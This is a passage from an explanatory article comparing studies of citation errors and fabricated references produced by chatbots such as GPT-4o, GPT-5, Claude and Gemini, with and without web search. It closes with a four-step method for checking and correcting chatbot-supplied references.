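The human pattern appears in more than one journal. In Putterman and Lossos's survey, 76% of errors were in the author or title. The numeric pattern also extends beyond ChatGPT in 2023. According to Rao and Callison-Burch's summary of earlier studies of several models, titles were the most accurate field in real citations and DOIs the least accurate, and errors in volumes and pages were frequent. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a test of the later model GPT-4o, 36% of the DOIs for real articles were wrong, compared with 15% of author lists.

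Part of the contrast comes from Walters and Wilder's matching rule, which excluded the worst name errors from ChatGPT's results. Chen and colleagues, who used no such rule, found that names were the least accurate field, though they did not test volumes or pages.

Even if the patterns do differ, one wrong page number is weak evidence that GPT-4 wrote a bibliography. Suppose GPT-4 wrote the bibliographies of one essay in five, and each bibliography lists ten real journal articles. GPT-4 got the volume, issue or pages wrong in 13% of cases, and Mohta's figures imply at most about 5% for people. At those rates, if errors occur independently, about 75% of GPT-4's lists and 40% of the human lists would have at least one such error. Because there are four times as many human lists, only about a third of the essays with an error would be GPT-4's.

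Three or more such errors in a list would be better evidence, since about three-quarters of the essays with that many would be GPT-4's, but only about 13% of GPT-4's lists would have that many. The human rate is also probably too low for students, whose essays don't go through a journal's editors, and a higher rate would make the test weaker. A student can also introduce a wrong year by copying from Google Scholar, or remove ChatGPT's errors by using PubMed's citation button.

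Author lists that are mostly wrong look like a better sign of AI use. In the 2021 conference papers, Bienz and colleagues found no citations with more than half of the authors wrong. In the 2025 papers they found 46, including some to works that they could not find at all. They can't prove that AI produced these, and none of the papers acknowledged using it for citations. But the change came after chatbots had spread, and ordinary misspellings were common in both years. Walters and Wilder would have classed most such citations as fabricated, so fabricated citations are probably stronger evidence of AI use than numeric errors in real ones.

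However, software can't identify AI-generated references just by flagging wrong authors. Denny and colleagues compared 39,620 references in computing education papers from 2021 to 2026 with the publisher's records, and looked closely at 828 whose authors didn't seem to match. In 229 cases the printed reference was correct and the database record was wrong, sometimes because of a garbled accented letter or a missing "et al." Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 were committee reports that people cite in many different ways.

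Only 225 of the 828 had real errors in the author field, and most of those left authors out. One omitted the second and third of a paper's six authors. After further checks, Denny and colleagues classed at most 17 of the 225 as hallucinated.

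## Errors in citations from later models, and how to correct them

The closest repeat of Walters and Wilder's study came in 2025. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Jake Linardon and colleagues at Deakin University in Australia asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 citations. The reviews covered major depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with slight or imagined flaws in one's appearance). For each disorder, the researchers requested one general overview and one review of the evidence on digital treatments.

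Linardon and colleagues, who used much the same matching rule as Walters and Wilder, found that GPT-4o fabricated 35 of its 176 citations. Of the 141 real ones, 64 (45%) had at least one error, almost twice GPT-4's rate in 2023.

The DOI was the field most often wrong, with errors in 51 of the 135 real citations for which it could be checked (38%, or 36% of all 141 real citations). Volume and page numbers were wrong in 30% of cases and years in 23%.

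Walters and Wilder had no separate category for wrong DOIs, which accounts for some of the gap. Without DOI errors, between 31% and 45% of GPT-4o's real citations would still be faulty. (The lower figure comes from counting only the errors in each of the six reviews' most error-prone field other than the DOI, since at least that many citations must be faulty.) Chance could explain the difference between 31% and GPT-4's 24%, so the study doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse, but it gives no sign of improvement either.

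The error rate varied greatly by topic. In the general overview of depression, 8 of 34 real citations had errors (24%), the same rate Walters and Wilder found for GPT-4 on mostly broad topics. In the general overview of body dysmorphic disorder, a much less studied condition, 18 of 21 real citations had errors (86%).

Linardon and colleagues write in their abstract that "nearly two-thirds" of the citations were fabricated or inaccurate, but their counts give 99 of 176, or 56%. The mistake likely comes from their discussion section, where they report 77 as the number of real citations with errors. That is the number without errors, and adding it to the 35 fabricated citations gives 112 of 176, or 64%.

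### Chatbots with web search

Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The models could search the web and had to return each record in BibTeX, a format that stores each field of a citation separately. Rao and Callison-Burch then checked up to nine fields per record, including the type of publication.

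The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the 2,793 records were correct in every field. Even that was under a lenient test, because Rao and Callison-Burch checked only the first author's surname in the author field. When they required every author's surname, the share of correct author fields fell by 11 percentage points, so the share of fully correct records could be as low as 40%.

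Accuracy depended heavily on how well known and how old the paper was. The popular papers were highly cited ones from 2010 to 2022, and the recent ones were from 2025 and 2026, mostly after the models' training data ended.

| Field | Correct, all papers | Correct, popular papers | Correct, recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 91.1% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 87.6% | 97.4% | 67.0% |
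| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 59.3% |
| All fields, including type | 83.6% | 92.7% | 65.0% |

The models searched the web for more than 97% of the recent papers, so failure to search doesn't explain the drop. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that a model often finds the right paper and then rebuilds the record from memory instead of copying it. They couldn't confirm this, because the companies don't reveal which parts of an answer come from a search result. Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of fields right for recent papers, against 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so how a company builds its search tool probably matters too.

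In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (July 2026), Qingfang Liu and colleagues found far fewer errors. They put 20 medical questions to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search, and asked for the individual studies behind each answer. They varied the wording and repeated each prompt four times, which produced 720 answers. Of the 7,676 citations they matched to real studies, 232 (3.0%) had errors in details such as the lead author, year, journal or pages. Claude had the highest error rate (5.9%) and Gemini the lowest (0.2%), though Gemini cited by far the fewest studies.

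### Why 3% and 49% can both be right

In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, only 16.4% of fields were faulty, but 49% of records had at least one faulty field. Records had about eight applicable fields on average. If faults were spread randomly across fields, only about 23% of records would have had no faults. The actual share was 51% because faults tended to occur in the same records.

About three-fifths of the faulty fields, or 10.1% of all fields, were missing. Another 3.5% of all fields were partly right, and about half of these were titles, mostly with small formatting differences. Only 2.8% were invented or taken from another paper. Walters and Wilder would have treated many of the omissions and title differences as formatting errors or ignored them, but we can't tell from the published figures how many of the faulty records would pass by their standard.

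The distinction between missing and wrong information matters most for DOIs. About a quarter of the DOI fields were faulty, including the 16% of records with no DOI. Of the DOIs the models supplied, roughly 10% were wrong, compared with 38% for GPT-4o in Linardon and colleagues' study. Some of the wrong DOIs belonged to a preprint of the right paper.

Liu and colleagues set no citation format. A citation counted as long as it identified one study, so a chatbot could name a clinical trial and add a link. Leaving out the volume and page numbers was not an error, and it removed the chance of getting them wrong. The chatbots also chose which studies to cite, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch assigned the papers, 58% of which were little cited or recent. Liu and colleagues explain how they identified each study but don't describe checking the citations field by field, so they may have missed some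 errors.

Other medical tests that required full details also found high error rates in references to real works. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines, of which 195 were fabricated and fewer than half were correct in all seven fields. So at least 46% of the real references had errors, though one of the seven fields was the PubMed number, which ChatGPT had often got wrong in 2023. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, 19 of 30 real references had errors, but all 30 came from a single output.

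### The same model without web search

Two more studies tested GPT-5.5, one of the models in Liu and colleagues' study, without web search. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it in full. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), Mobini, Algaba and Ginis asked the model for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, first with its reasoning effort (how much it works through a task before answering) set to low, then with it set to high.

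| Study of GPT-5.5 | Web search | What counted as an error | Real citations with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* | Yes | A wrong detail among those given | 1.5% |
| Mobini and colleagues | No | Wrong or missing year, conflicting identifier, or poor match in title or authors | At least 21% (low effort), at least 15% (high effort) |
| Topaz and colleagues | No | Wrong journal or year, or any listed author wrong | 37% |

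The last two rows are calculated from the published totals. The figure from Topaz and colleagues covers only references with a working DOI or PubMed number. Neither study checked volumes or pages, so the true rates without search are probably higher.

The table suggests that web search helps a lot, but the studies also differ in their prompts and standards. Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, made a fairer comparison by giving the same prompts to ChatGPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with search on and off. They collected 1,947 references on ear, nose and throat medicine from these and two older versions. Both set-ups with search did better than all four without it, but only 51% of the references from the best, ChatGPT-4.1 with search, were accurate, so references still need to be checked.

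Across all 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested, the author list was by far the least accurate field they checked. Among references with a working identifier, the journal was right in 97% and the year in 96%, but the author list in only 52%. Typically, the first author was real and the model had invented the co-authors. In *CiteAnchor*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) found a similar pattern in faulty citations from real papers. Of the 252 that they could trace to a real work, 185 (73%) were wrong only in the authors.

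This looks like a reversal of the 2023 pattern, in which numbers were wrong more often than names, but the difference is partly due to Walters and Wilder's matching rule, which hid the worst author errors. Topaz and colleagues also checked authors only where the identifier worked, and a model that gets the identifier right probably gets the year right too. Where the title was real but no identifier worked, 35% of the years were wrong. Across both groups, about 13% of the years were wrong, not far below GPT-4's 16%.

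### Models released since July 2026

The newest model in these studies is Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June 2026. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, includes newer models but instead measures whether the sections of law that a model cites from memory exist. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692.

These results show that the best new models almost never invent a section of Thai law. The test doesn't measure how often they get a detail of a real citation wrong, because a reference to the wrong section passes as long as that section exists. A section number also has no authors, pages or DOI to get wrong. The near-zero rate may not apply to journal articles, since GPT-5.5 found real papers in most cases and still got many of their authors wrong.

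### How to check and correct a citation

A person with a reference list from a chatbot can correct most errors in four steps:

1. Search for the title together with the first author's surname, and make sure that both match an existing work.
2. Open the publisher's record for that work.
3. Replace every field of the citation with the one in the record, including fields that look right.
4. Follow the DOI and confirm that it opens the same work.

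GPT-4.1's faulty citation of the 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and others shows why the third step covers every field. Correcting only the year, from 2023 to 2020, would leave the citation naming a journal that never published the paper.

The search should start from the title because a chatbot's DOI can lead somewhere else. Pastucha and colleagues found DOIs that were wrong only in the last digit and so belonged to a different paper. In Linardon and colleagues' study, 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to fabricated citations opened real but unrelated articles. A working link therefore doesn't show that a citation is correct. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) gave models a tool for testing links, which cut GPT-5.1's rate of dead links from 16.0% to 0.6%. But the tool tests only whether a page exists,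 so a person still has to compare the page's title with the one in the citation.

The publisher's page is a better source than a database entry, because Denny and colleagues found many database records with garbled or incomplete author lists. If a work exists as both a preprint and a journal article, all the fields should come from the same version, because mixing the two can produce a citation that matches neither.

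Rao and Callison-Burch tested an automated version of the third step. They used a program called clibib to fetch a database record for each of the 931 papers. They then gave each model its original entry and the record, and told it to compare the titles. If the titles matched, the model was to copy every field the record contained and keep its own values for the rest.

Correcting the entries in a separate step from the search raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%, and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. That figure was 4.8% when GPT-5 and Claude searched the web, used clibib and wrote the entry in one process, so keeping the search and the correction separate evidently helps.

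The test probably overstates what an ordinary user would achieve. The program looked up each paper by the link or DOI in the researchers' data, whereas a user has only the chatbot's citation. Rao and Callison-Burch had also used clibib to build much of their answer key, so a correction could agree with the key because both came from the same source. To check for this, they looked only at the three subject areas where they had compared records with a second database. The gain there was larger, at 32 percentage points against 27, so the shared source is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

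Copying a citation record directly from a database is safer than letting a model rewrite it. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers and had it find the full citations in three ways. With web search alone, 28.2% of the entries were perfect. When the model searched the DBLP computer science database and wrote the entries itself, 47.1% were perfect, and most of the rest lacked details such as the DOI or pages. When software exported the chosen record straight to a file, 82.7% were perfect. The answer key also came from DBLP, so an exported record was almost certain to match if it was for the right paper, but the omissions in the second method show that a model can lose details when it rewrites a record.

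### When the record is for the wrong paper

Direct export didn't help when the model chose the wrong paper, which happened in 15.7% of Szeider's cases. Rao and Callison-Burch's correction method had the same weakness. It fully repaired 57.9% of the entries with one or two faulty fields, but only two of the 14 entries (14.3%) in which the model had supplied another paper's details.

Errors are easier to correct when the title is right. In one entry, Gemini 3 Flash gave the right title, authors, year and conference for a 2012 paper on social networks, but listed the pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556. Searching for the title finds the paper's record, which has the correct pages.

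GPT-5 made the harder kind of error when asked for a 2016 paper on where cancer returns after surgery to remove a kidney and ureter. It gave the details of another 2016 paper on the same disease with the same first author, Yamashita. A search for that title finds a real paper, and the publisher's record confirms it, so all four steps can succeed even though the wrong paper is in the list. Even when clibib fetched the right record, the model was instructed to keep its own entry if the titles differed, so the error could remain.

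The person checking has to compare the cited work with the one they wanted, or read enough of it to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. This check matters most when a writer asks a chatbot to complete a half-remembered reference.

Sometimes the search in the first step finds no clear match. Tong and colleagues accept a paper whose authors differ from those cited if its title matches almost exactly. If the title is only close in meaning, they also require an identifier in the citation that points to the same paper. If nothing meets these conditions, or several works remain plausible, they offer no correction, because a guess could replace one false reference with another. By these rules, 171 of their 423 faulty citations had no recoverable source. Their software, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, reached the right outcome for 74.7% of the 423 citations, so a person should still review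 its corrections before using them.
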